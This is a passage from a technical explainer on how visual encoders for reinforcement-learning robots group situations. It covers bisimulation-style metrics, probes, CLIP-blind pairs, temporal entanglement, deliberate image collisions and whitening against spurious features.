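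Suppose a robot turns the handle in blue rooms and fetches the key in red ones, whether or not the door is locked. Its unlocked doors in red and blue rooms are at distance 1, because it leaves the blue room and stays in the red one. In the red room, the locked and unlocked doors are at distance 0. The on-policy metric therefore judges which situations are alike by the robot's mistaken behavior. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the on-policy metric ignores irrelevant variation if the policy does, but carries no such guarantee for other policies, even optimal ones.

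An on-policy distance can also merge states that need different actions. In Castro's example, the two states yield the same reward at every step under the best policy, so their on-policy distance is 0. A head that received identical embeddings for them could not learn to choose *a* in one and *b* in the other.

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case with random policies. In each of two states, the agent picks at random between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The rewarded action differs between the states, but the average rewards are equal, so the on-policy distance is 0. They propose drawing an action separately in each state and averaging the reward gap over the draws, which gives 0.5 before any future difference is added. But comparing the first state with itself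 also gives 0.5, so the larger distance alone is not enough to conclude that the rewarded actions differ.

**MICo**, which Castro and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two states by drawing a next state independently from each and taking the average distance between the draws. It doesn't have to find the matching of next states that minimizes this average. The average is easy to estimate from samples, but it puts a state with random outcomes at a positive distance from itself.

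Suppose the robot can only ring a bell. Someone answers 50% of the time in one building and 60% of the time in another, and an answer brings a reward of 1 on the next step. The buildings have values of 0.45 and 0.54, and the on-policy distance between them is 0.09, which equals the difference in value. The MICo distance between them is 0.45, and so is the MICo distance between the first building and itself.

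In practice, encoders trained with MICo learn a *reduced* version of the distance, which subtracts the average of the two self-distances. For the two buildings this leaves 0.45 − ½(0.45 + 0.432) = 0.009, a tenth of the difference in value, so reduced MICo breaks the value bound. A small difference in probability adds only its square to the reduced distance, so the encoder places situations with slightly different odds almost together.

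In their 2023 paper, Castro and colleagues expressed the reduced distance as a kernel. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is

*k*(*s*, *t*) = 1 − ½ |*R*(*s*, π) − *R*(*t*, π)| + γ × (average *k* between independently drawn next states).

The squared distance between this kernel's embeddings equals reduced MICo. The kernel form yields a weaker value bound, with an extra term of √2σ / (1 − γ), where σ limits how widely the next step's reward can vary by chance. If nothing is random, the extra term is zero. In the bell example, σ is 0.5 and the extra term is about 7.1, which is far too large for the bound to be useful for a difference of 0.09.

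The kernel form also shows that an encoder could represent these distances, because reduced MICo fits exactly into Euclidean space as squared distances. Many other sets of distances don't fit exactly, whatever the number of dimensions. For a million distinguishable states, about 440 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within 50% of its target, and about 2,760 are enough to keep it within 20%. The formula behind these figures gives a sufficient number of dimensions, so fewer may work.

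*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) defines the *policy similarity metric*, which replaces the reward gap with the difference between the best policies' choices in the two states and keeps the discounted Wasserstein term. Two states are close under this metric if the agent should do the same thing in both, now and later.

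This metric suits an agent that copies the best action from the nearest known state. If the agent uses the metric to find that state, its total disagreement with the best policy, discounted over time, is at most (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times the starting distance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 19 times the starting distance, but the total can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. Computing the distance also requires the best policy in the new situations, which the agent lacks. Agarwal and colleagues use the metric during training, where they can find good policies, and rely on the encoder to extend the pattern to new situations.

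The table gives the distances for the examples so far, plus one with a richer reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the second to fourth columns of numbers assume the best policy.

| Pair of situations | Exact metric | On-policy | Reduced MICo | Policy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked doors, red and blue walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked and unlocked doors | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | at least 1 |
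| Unlocked doors that pay 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same reward at every step, from different actions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bells answered 50% and 60% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0 |

The fourth row shows why the on-policy metric and MICo are dangerous for a head that chooses actions. If the head predicts values instead, policy similarity is the risky choice, because it merges doors that give a reward of 1 with doors that give a reward of 2.

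Agarwal and colleagues compared the approaches on a game in which a block must jump over an obstacle. They trained on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested on the other 268. With randomly altered training images and training cases spread widely over the grid, agents solved 50.7% of the test cases. Adding the on-policy metric lowered this to 41.4%, while adding policy similarity instead raised it to 87.0%. But without the altered images, and with the training cases bunched together, policy similarity solved 9.3%, against 17.9% for a method that transferred actions using bisimulation.

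### Training an encoder to match the distances

Researchers cannot compute the full table for images, so they train the encoder to approximate it. Each update uses two stored steps, each with an observation, a reward and the next observation. The target distance between the two current embeddings is the difference between the rewards plus γ times the distance between the two next embeddings. If γ is 0.9, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the next embeddings are 0.2 apart, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18. If the current embeddings are 0.4 apart, the update moves them farther apart.

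Methods differ mainly in how they handle random outcomes. Some assume the next embedding follows a normal distribution, for which a type of Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. Others use samples, as MICo does. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses a prediction loss in place of the Wasserstein term. If the encoder is frozen, only a layer added on top of it can learn the distances. Toso and colleagues train such a layer and drop the reward term, so training needs no task-specific labels.

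The target depends on the embeddings that training is changing, and this can go wrong when rewards are rare. No on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. If every reward the agent has received so far is 0, all the correct distances are 0, and an encoder that gives every image the same embedding fits them perfectly. A robot rewarded only for opening a door would train its encoder to *collapse* in this way until it first opened one.

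Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prevent this by replacing the observed rewards with random samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor's spread can't fall to zero, so the average distance between states can't either. The randomness doesn't show which states are alike, because it adds as much distance between a state and an identical copy as between two different states with the same prediction. Useful distances have to come from differences in the predicted averages, which Liang and colleagues train on rewards over the next several steps.

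Predicted rewards worked better than real ones on most of the three simulated robot-arm tasks tested. The full system, which also gives the agent a bonus for exploring, reached best success rates of 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back. These results come from three training runs per task.

A good fit to the target distances can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that the encoder has learned to match them. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) froze an encoder and trained a separate network to output the distance between any two embeddings. The network quickly fitted the targets even though the encoder could not change. When they used the same kind of network in normal training, with the encoder free to learn, the agent's performance fell substantially because the distance network absorbed the training signal that should have reorganized the embeddings.

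Low error from a flexible distance network shows that a frozen encoder's embeddings contain enough information to work out which situations in those data are alike. Alike situations may still be far apart in the embedding space, and a nearest-neighbour policy or a simple head depends on their being close.

The repair in PAMD restricts the distance to a weighted version of Euclidean distance, with weights that can vary from pair to pair. It can never exceed the plain Euclidean distance, apart from a tiny constant, so embeddings that nearly coincide stay close. With the encoder frozen, the error now stopped well above zero, and with the encoder trainable it fell to about the level of the unrestricted network. Roh and colleagues added this distance to DBC, an earlier on-policy method, and compared average scores over five runs on simulated control tasks:

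| Task | DBC | DBC with PAMD |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 710 | 818 |
| Run (cheetah) | 350 | 524 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 630 | 860 |
| Hop | 33 | 181 |

These gains start from a weak baseline. In the much larger study by Luo and colleagues, which covered 370 combinations of task and distraction, DBC consistently did worst of the seven methods. Two methods with no metric did well, including DeepMDP, which trains the encoder so that a small model can predict the reward and the next embedding. Luo and colleagues raised DeepMDP's score on a hard finger-turning task from 168 to 926 by adding a layer that normalizes the embeddings.

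Luo and colleagues then trained encoders on the metric loss alone, using experience collected by a separate agent. They checked whether the encoders placed observations of the same task state with different distractions closer together than random pairs. The metric helped somewhat, but training the encoder to predict its own next embedding helped more, and combining the two generally gave no improvement over prediction alone. Some of the success that earlier papers credited to learned metrics may therefore have come from the prediction loss and normalization used with them.

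The same study lists reasons why the learned distances miss their targets. An on-policy metric needs rewards from the current policy, but the stored steps come from older versions of it. The model that predicts next states also makes errors, and other training losses push the encoder away from the target distances.

Better definitions may still help. Zhang and colleagues added MICo and a similar method, SimSR, to an agent called DrQ-v2. In their original form, both methods scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven of nine control tasks. With the revised reward gap, an encoder for state-action pairs, and a learned balance between present and future differences, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR did so on all nine. The MICo and SimSR scores average only three runs each, while the DrQ-v2 scores average six and come from an earlier paper by another group. The tasks also had no added distractions,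 so these results do not contradict Luo and colleagues. The learned balance is a drawback for anyone who wants a fixed standard, since training adjusts the target to fit the current embeddings.

### How far to trust the standard

Even a perfectly computed metric misses differences that the reward leaves out. Suppose the household robot is rewarded only for getting out. Then a room with a cat asleep behind the door is at distance 0 from a room without one, provided the door opens equally well. If the builder adds a penalty of 0.01 for hitting the cat, the rooms are 0.01 apart, and a learned encoder with typical errors of 0.05 may still merge them. Delay also makes distances small. At a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 1 in reward that appears only after 50 steps adds about 0.005 to the distance.

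If two situations that ought to be treated differently are at distance 0, the reward or the model of the task leaves something out. Policy similarity has the same problem, because the reward determines which policy is best. A builder should therefore check the reward before looking for a fault in the encoder.

A second limit comes from the data. Castro proved that, in tasks without randomness, estimates from samples converge to the true metric if the sampling keeps returning to every possible pair of steps. But real agents see only the states their policies lead them to. Luo and colleagues therefore score an encoder only on states the agent's policy visits, and note that the agent has no reason to filter out distractions in other states.

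This is a serious gap when the concern is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. In the earlier building example, every blue room had an unlocked door and every red room had a locked one. In a simplified version, there is no key, and the robot can only try the handle. The intended reward is 1 for getting out, and a proxy reward is 1 for trying the handle in a blue room. With one action and one attempt, the distance between two situations is the difference in their rewards.

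| Pair | Met in training? | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red locked, blue unlocked | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red locked, blue locked | no | 0 | 1 |
| Blue locked, blue unlocked | no | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on the only pair in the training data and disagree completely on the others. An encoder could match every distance in that data and still arrange the remaining situations by wall colour. Neither more experience in the same building nor a more accurate estimate of the metric would change this.

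The definition does cover the missing rows. A builder who has the reward as a program, and a simulator that can vary lock and wall colour independently, can compute those rows before the robot encounters the rooms they describe. This helps only if the program expresses the intended goal, because a program that rewards blue rooms would produce the last column. People's judgements of which scenes are alike can provide a check without a reward, but people may not know what the task requires either.

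## Measuring what the encoder merges, separates and contains

Once the builder knows which situations should count as alike, the next step is to find out which ones the encoder groups together. Most of the measurements use the encoder, some images of the task and, ideally, a simulator that can change one part of a scene without changing the rest, and they don't require a trained agent.

### Changing one factor at a time

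The simplest measurement is to photograph a scene, change one thing, photograph it again and record how far the embedding moves. For the household robot, the builder would first change only whether the door is locked, then only the paint on the walls. A reliable average requires many rooms, because the lock's effect on the embedding may depend on lighting and camera angle.

A distance means little by itself, so the builder also needs two reference values. One is the distance between two photographs of an unchanged scene, which comes only from camera noise. The other is the average distance between unrelated scenes. Suppose these are 0.015 and 0.60. If changing the lock moves the embedding by 0.02, that is barely more than the noise, while a move of 0.30 from changing the walls is half the average distance between unrelated scenes.

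Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a small platform game for this kind of measurement. In one set of images, the agent's position and the layout varied while the appearance stayed the same. In the other, the task state was fixed and only the background, the agent's appearance or the number of look-alike characters changed. Along the ten main directions of variation, the two sets of embeddings differed by about 0.60 standard deviations on average. Two random halves of the first set differed by only 0.007, so chance can't explain the gap. However, part of the gap may come from using only one task state in the second set. Pairing each image with an altered copy of itself avoids this problem.

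The builder should measure the embedding that the head will read, because different layers of an encoder represent different things. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, its middle layers encode objects, and its later layers encode the scene as a whole. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) also found that even recent CLIP variants are biased towards the centre of the image, so the embedding may capture a lock in the middle of the frame but miss one at the edge.

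### Comparing the order of distances

The next measurement is a *rank correlation*, which compares the order of the encoder's distances with the order the task requires. It replaces each distance with its position in the sorted list, gives tied distances the average of their positions, and correlates the positions. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they have no overall relation.

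The four rooms from the door scene form six pairs. The required distances below are the exact bisimulation distances, and the encoder distances are invented.

| What differs | Number of pairs | Required distance | Encoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls only | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lock only | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Walls and lock | 2 | 1 | 0.301 |

The rank correlation is 0. If the two scales were swapped, so that the encoder represented locks strongly and walls weakly, it would put no pair in the wrong order. The correlation would still be only 0.87, because the required distances contain more ties than the encoder's. The builder should therefore compare a correlation with the highest one the required distances allow.

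This encoder gets the lock badly wrong, although a score of 0 makes it look merely uninformative. Of the eight possible comparisons between a pair that should be close and a pair that should be far apart, the encoder gets four right. All four involve rooms that differ in both walls and lock, which the encoder places far apart only because of the walls. Among pairs that differ in a single factor, it gets none of the four comparisons right. Randomly chosen photographs can hide the same fault because they usually differ in many ways.

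The number of pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A hundred scenes form 4,950 pairs, but each scene appears in 99 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. To see how high a correlation could arise by chance, the builder can shuffle the embeddings among the scenes, recompute the correlation and repeat this many times.

### Searching for collisions

The first two measurements cover only the factors the builder thought of, but a search can find others. *Eyes Wide Shut?* searches two large photograph collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 for one encoder, CLIP, but below 0.6 for another, DINOv2. The paper calls these *CLIP-blind pairs*. Their CLIP embeddings are nearly the same while their DINOv2 embeddings differ widely, so CLIP has probably missed a visible difference between the images.

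For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and 0.6 to a distance of 0.89. CLIP-blind pairs are therefore near-collisions, which a steep enough head could still separate. How serious they are depends on how high CLIP's similarity scores are for unrelated pictures, so the 0.95 threshold doesn't automatically carry over to another system.

The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. GPT-4 then sorted the differences into nine patterns:

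- orientation and direction
- presence of a specific feature
- state or condition
- quantity
- position relative to other things
- colour and appearance
- physical structure
- written text
- camera viewpoint

Several of these matter to a robot, including state (whether a door is open) and relative position (whether a gripper is above or beside a cup).

A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests encoders on 15 image pairs for each of the nine patterns. The encoder has to match both images in a pair to the right captions, so guessing each match independently would succeed on 25% of pairs. The original CLIP scored about 20%. A CLIP-style model with five billion parameters scored 33.3%, and the best model in the study, DFN, scored 39.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

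Newer encoders score higher than the original CLIP, but not much higher than DFN. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) lists 35.6% for SigLIP 2 and 41.5% for CLIP-IN, a version trained for fine detail. It also lists 53.7% to 61.5% for embedding models built on seven-billion-parameter language models. However, these models' scores on individual patterns differ by half of what one pair would contribute, so they may be based on single images instead of pairs, which would raise the chance level to 50%.

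Attempts to repair existing CLIP models have had smaller effects. Gong, Jiang and colleagues trained CLIP so that its similarity scores for pairs of images were closer to DINOv2's, and gained 2.2 to 3.0 points (*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, 2025). *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) raised an already repaired CLIP from 25.2% to 26.7%, and reached 31.8% with MetaCLIP, a model trained on different data.

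The benchmark is too small for most of these comparisons. It has 135 pairs, so the gain from 25.2% to 26.7% is only two more pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting scores on single patterns, where one pair is worth 6.67 points. For example, the original CLIP's colour score was 53.3% with images 224 pixels wide but 20.0% with images 336 pixels wide. Near 40%, the overall score has a standard error of about 4 points. The improvement from CLIP to CLIP-IN is therefore real, but the difference between CLIP-IN and DFN may be noise.

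The two-encoder search can't find anything that both encoders miss. A builder with a simulator or recorded actions doesn't need the second encoder. For each pair of images, the builder divides the difference between the correct actions by the distance between the embeddings, then inspects the pairs with the highest ratios. Each ratio is the minimum steepness the head would need to get both situations right.

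### Frames that look the same on the way down and the way up

In robot recordings, many of the pairs with high ratios come from the same attempt at a task. When a gripper reaches down for a block, closes and lifts it, the camera images are nearly the same on the way down and on the way up because the fingers and the block occupy few pixels, yet the correct actions are opposite. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues call this *temporal entanglement* in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (2025). Joint readings don't always distinguish the two directions, because the arm passes through almost the same positions in both.

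The experiments covered 14 frozen encoders and ten simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. The encoders included CLIP, MAE, DINOv2 and three trained specifically for robotics. Each head was a four-layer network trained to imitate the demonstrations, with five training runs for each combination of encoder and task.

Their remedy adds the number of steps since the attempt began to the head's input, encoded as 64 numbers using sine and cosine waves of different lengths. One sine and cosine pair repeats every 100 steps. Its values are 0.95 and 0.31 at step 20, and −0.59 and −0.81 at step 60. These points are 1.9 apart, so the head can distinguish the two moments even if the image embeddings are identical.

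Average success across all encoders and tasks rose from 56.1% to 63.4%. It reached only 58.3% when the head received the three most recent embeddings and the differences between them. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that consecutive frames have such similar embeddings that the differences are often close to zero.

The clock did not help on every task. When the robot had to carry an object over a wall, average success fell from about 55% to 52% with the clock, but rose to about 71% with recent frames. A clock shows how much time has passed, and recent frames can show which way things are moving. If someone delays the robot, the clock may indicate the lifting stage while the gripper is still moving down. Tsagkas and colleagues also expect problems on long tasks with several stages, and suggest restarting the clock at each stage.

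More elaborate ways of handling time did not remove the problem. A head that read the last 12 steps averaged 68.0% success on four tasks, and 86.3% with the clock added. Three encoders trained on video reached only 56.9%, 45.5% and 18.8% without the clock. The same clustering of frames appears in recordings from real robots, so simple simulated graphics are not the only cause.

### Collisions made on purpose

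The collisions described so far are accidents, but people can also create them deliberately when the encoder is public. Anyone can download CLIP or DINOv2 and compute the embedding of any image. Someone who knows that an agent uses one of these encoders can look for an image that people see as one thing but that the encoder places close to images of something else.

The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its training data, because no head can separate two images that have the same encoding. If the encodings are only close, success depends on how sharply the head's output changes between them. Freezing makes the problem worse in one respect, because the agent uses exactly the encoder the attacker has examined, and the same image may work against every other agent built on it.

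The CLIP-blind pairs show that faults found by examining an encoder alone can carry over to systems built on it. The search that found the pairs used only CLIP and DINOv2. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that receive images through CLIP. Across the nine visual patterns, each model's scores correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

A robot is harder to fool than a program that accepts image files, because the collision has to hold as angle, distance and lighting change. If the agent also uses a second encoder with different training, or a sensor that isn't a camera, the attacker has to match that too. Testing the agent on ordinary scenes provides little reassurance, because a deliberate collision may not resemble anything in them.

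### Inspecting the leading principal components

While collisions concern individual pairs, *principal component analysis* describes how the whole set of embeddings varies. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the earlier example with keys and balls, colour had a scale of 3 and shape a scale of 1, so their variances are 9 and 1. Colour is therefore the first component and accounts for 90% of the variation.

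The leading components matter because the head learns to use high-variance directions most easily. To see what a component represents, the builder can sort the images by their position along it, look at those at both ends, and then check which of the single-factor changes move the embedding along it.

A few components often account for most of the variation in an encoder's embeddings. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that the first ten accounted for more than 88% in an encoder trained on their platform game, and about 82% in a frozen DINOv2 shown a simulated door-opening task. When they changed the game's background, 87.5% of the squared shift in the average embedding fell along the game encoder's first ten components, although the background had never varied in the training images.

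This result helps explain why new wallpaper can confuse an agent. The change in appearance mostly moves the embedding along directions the head probably already uses, so the head may respond as if the agent had moved. If the change moved the embedding in a completely new direction, a head that ignored that direction would be unaffected. The pattern held for DINOv2 with mild changes of background video, but with stronger changes, more of the variation fell outside the first ten components.

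A plot of the leading components can't show that an encoder has missed something, because a lock that accounts for 0.1% of the variation may be perfectly readable in the hundredth component. The components also depend on the images and may not correspond to single factors. For instance, changing the agent's texture in the platform game alters the same pixels that show its position.

### Comparing the encoder with people

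When nobody can write down the required distances, the builder can ask people to judge similarity. A common method is the *odd-one-out* task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that belongs least. The encoder's choice is the image outside the pair with the closest embeddings. Random choices would agree with people a third of the time.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) applied this test to several encoders at three levels of abstraction. At one level, the worst encoder agreed with people about 35% of the time, barely better than chance. After further training to match human judgements, it agreed with them 68.6% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other (61.9%).

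An encoder can match people's choices more often than people match each other's, because people disagree. If 70% of people pick one image and 30% pick another, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while an encoder that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 70% of them. The builder therefore needs several judgements for each question to estimate the highest possible score. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), a CLIP encoder with further training matched people's similarity choices for images 71.1% of the time. Most of the image pairs had only one vote, so it is hard to know how much higher the score could have been.

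An encoder can perform well on other tests and still give similarity scores that don't match people's judgements. *Aligned Machine* (2026) makes this point about widely used text and image encoders, and compares their scores directly with crowdsourced judgements.

The instructions matter at least as much as the number of judges. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites two classic results from psychology. In 1977, Tversky argued that distances can't represent human similarity, because people's judgements change with context and with the order in which two things are compared. In 1986, Nosofsky showed that distances can fit the judgements very well if each context has its own feature weights.

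A person asked to sort the four rooms by overall resemblance may well sort them by wall colour, but would sort them by lock if asked which rooms call for the same action. An encoder can agree closely with people's general sense of similarity and still be wrong for the robot, so the question people are asked should describe the robot's task.

### Reading facts with a probe

Distances show how strongly a fact affects the embedding, but not whether the embedding contains it. To test that, the builder keeps the encoder frozen and trains a *probe*, a small model that predicts one fact, such as whether the door is locked, from the embedding. The builder labels some images, trains the probe on part of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The probe is usually linear, because a large network could itself do much of the computation needed to derive the fact.

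Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used probes to explain a well-known weakness of CLIP. The model often matches an image of a red cube and a blue sphere to the caption "blue cube and red sphere" instead of "red cube and blue sphere". On computer-generated images of simple shapes, it matched the correct caption 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

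One possible explanation was that the image embedding listed the colours and shapes without recording which went together. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict that object's colour from eight options. No combination of object and colour appeared in both the training and test images, so the probes could not rely on memorized combinations. The probes predicted the right colour 96% of the time.

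A probe could reach 50% using only which two colours were in the picture, and not which object had which. The 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours is therefore too weak a comparison, so Koishigarina and colleagues trained another encoder only to recognize which colours and objects were present. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%. CLIP scored 30 points higher than this, which is much better evidence than its lead over chance that CLIP's image embeddings record which colour belongs to which object.

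CLIP's image and text encoders both stored the information, but in different directions. A single linear layer, applied to the text embeddings and trained to align them with the image embeddings, raised caption-matching accuracy on test images from 58% to 95%. However, probe accuracy on the image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

Counting gives a similar result. Gong and colleagues report that one CLIP model counted objects correctly 19.4% of the time by matching images to captions, while a linear probe on the same encoder reached 41.3%. An agent that picks its target by comparing camera images with a written command therefore has a weakness that a trained head on the image embeddings could avoid. The gap also means that a low MMVP-VLM score doesn't prove a collision between images.

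### Checking that the probe did not do the learning itself

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing labels. With an embedding of 384 numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels for almost any set of up to 385 images. Testing on held-out images doesn't always reveal this. Suppose the builder photographs 50 doors many times, and each door stays either locked or unlocked throughout. A probe could learn to recognize the individual doors and answer correctly on new photographs of the same doors.

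A *control task* measures how much of the probe's accuracy could come from memorizing. The builder tosses a coin for each door, labels all photographs of that door with the result and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. If accuracy is 95% for the lock and 90% for the coin tosses, memorizing could explain most of the probe's success. The embedding probably represents the lock if accuracy on the coin tosses is only 55%. A smaller probe usually widens the gap between the two scores.

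Testing on doors outside the training set is a further check, since memorized answers don't help there. The builder should also make sure that nothing else in the images reveals whether a door is locked. If most locked doors are in red rooms, a probe trained to find locks may detect red walls instead. Test images in which locks and wall color vary independently would expose this.

### Why an agent may ignore what a probe can read

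A successful probe shows that a head could use a fact, but the agent's own head may not use it. The probe learns from a correct label for every image, while the head learns from actions or rewards. If wall colour predicts these just as well as the lock does during training, the head may learn to use wall colour instead.

The scale of the feature matters too. A probe without a weight penalty can read a feature at a very small scale, such as shape at 0.01 in the earlier example, while a penalized head barely responds to it. A probe can therefore succeed even when the distances between embeddings barely depend on the fact it predicts.

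To check whether the agent uses a fact, the builder has to change it and watch the behaviour. One way is to alter the embedding just enough to flip the probe's answer from locked to unlocked, then see whether the agent's action changes. In a similar test on five video games, Zelezetsky and colleagues shifted the embedding by 0.9 standard deviations along the leading principal component and measured the change in the agent's action probabilities. The change was roughly four to twelve times as large in Heist as in the other games.

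An altered embedding may not match any real image, so the agent's response to it can be misleading. A lack of response is also hard to interpret, because the embedding may represent the lock in several places and the head may read one that wasn't altered. Changing the lock in the scene itself is a better test when the builder can do it.

### Whether readable facts predict success

Probes can help in choosing an encoder, even though an agent may ignore some of what its encoder represents. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders, including CLIP, MAE, DINOv2 and R3M, which was made for robotics. In three robot simulators, they trained linear probes to recover the full state of the scene, including each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the position of the arm.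 They rescaled each score so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the results.

They then trained robot policies on the same encoders, mostly frozen, with 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows how well the probe score and three alternatives predicted the policies' success. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation.

| Simulator | State probes | Training on five demonstrations | Error in predicted actions | ImageNet accuracy |
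|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | 0.62 | −0.47 | −0.66 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.69 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.29 | −0.02 |

The probes did best in every row, and they didn't require training a policy. Action error did poorly, which fits the earlier cabinet-door experiment, where it barely distinguished a useful encoder from a useless one.

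With only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.93. The result is more convincing than any single row because it is consistent across simulators. Dong and colleagues also tested five of the encoders on a real robot arm, with two tasks and 100 trials of each, and found a similarly strong relation between performance on the arm and the probe scores from the simulator.

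They also report how large the ranking mistakes were. For each encoder, they took the pair in which the probe score favoured the worse encoder and the gap in success rate was largest. These gaps averaged between 1 and 7 percentage points, depending on the simulator, so a builder who chose by probe score would usually end up with an encoder close to the best.

No encoder was best in every simulator. CLIP and DINOv2 did relatively badly in MetaWorld, which has cartoonish graphics, while both versions of DINO did well in the more realistic kitchens of RoboCasa. The best predictor of success also varied. Object size, which shows how well the encoder outlines an object, predicted success best in MetaWorld and came close to the full score in RoboCasa. For the WidowX arm, object orientation predicted success better than the full score did.

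The probes receive a box around each object, so their score doesn't show whether the head could find the object by itself. The score is also an average over many facts, which can hide a failure on any one of them. An encoder could score well on positions, sizes and lighting and still lose the lock, so the builder needs a separate probe for every fact that should change the agent's actions.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide outside robotics too. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared two public versions of each of 20 image networks. The second version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but it didn't always transfer better to new kinds of objects. A better predictor was the number of directions over which an encoder spreads the images of a single class, counting mainly those that matter for telling classes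 apart. Encoders that squeezed each class into fewer directions tended to transfer worse. This measure needs no images from the new task, so it can help narrow down a long list of encoders before anyone builds a simulator.

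## Predicting which incidental features the agent will follow

A probe can't show whether a head will use the lock or the wall colour when both fit the rewards equally well. Wall colour is then a *spurious feature*, one that goes with the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. As in the key-and-ball example, the encoder's scales can determine which feature the head uses. According to Holstege and colleagues, penalizing a head's weights discourages it from using low-variance features. The same bias occurs without a penalty when a linear head sorts embeddings into two classes.

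### Why high-variance features are cheap to use

Call the two classes +1 and −1, and let *x* be an embedding minus the average embedding. The head outputs *w* · *x*, and the sign of this number gives the class. If some *w* gets every training label right, gradient descent on the usual classification loss turns *w* towards the *max-margin classifier*. This is the shortest *w* that satisfies

*y*ᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ) ≥ 1

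for every training example *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ. A very weak penalty on large weights leads to the same classifier.

Principal components show which features this rule favours. Let λₖ be the variance of the embeddings along component *k*, and let *x*ₖ and *w*ₖ be the parts of *x* and *w* that lie along it. Now rescale both:

*z*ₖ = *x*ₖ / √λₖ and *v*ₖ = √λₖ *w*ₖ.

The product *v*ₖ*z*ₖ equals *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, so the head's outputs stay the same. The squared length of *w*, which training makes as small as it can, becomes

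Σ *w*ₖ² = Σ *v*ₖ² / λₖ.

Every *z*ₖ has a variance of 1, so *v*ₖ measures how strongly component *k* changes the output across the training data. The classifier therefore minimizes the sum of these squared influences, each divided by the variance of its component. An influence of 1 adds 1 to this sum if the component's variance is 1, but only 0.04 if the variance is 25.

Suppose the encoder represents blue and red walls as 5 and −5, and unlocked and locked doors as 1 and −1. If blue walls always appear with unlocked doors in training, and red walls with locked ones, the shortest *w* that meets the condition is (5/26, 1/26). In a blue room with an unlocked door, the walls contribute 0.96 to the output and the lock contributes 0.04. If the door is locked instead, the output is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, so the robot still turns the handle.

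### Whitening the embeddings

*Whitening* means training the head on *z* instead of *x*. The penalty becomes Σ *v*ₖ², so the variance of a component no longer matters. The builder doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, or even to know that one exists. *Standardization*, which is more common, scales each number in the embedding separately to variance 1. It doesn't remove the correlations between the numbers, so some directions still vary more than others.

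Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on artificial data with 1,000 training examples. A core feature was close to the label, which was +1 or −1. A spurious feature was five times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in testing, no better than chance. The other features were noise.

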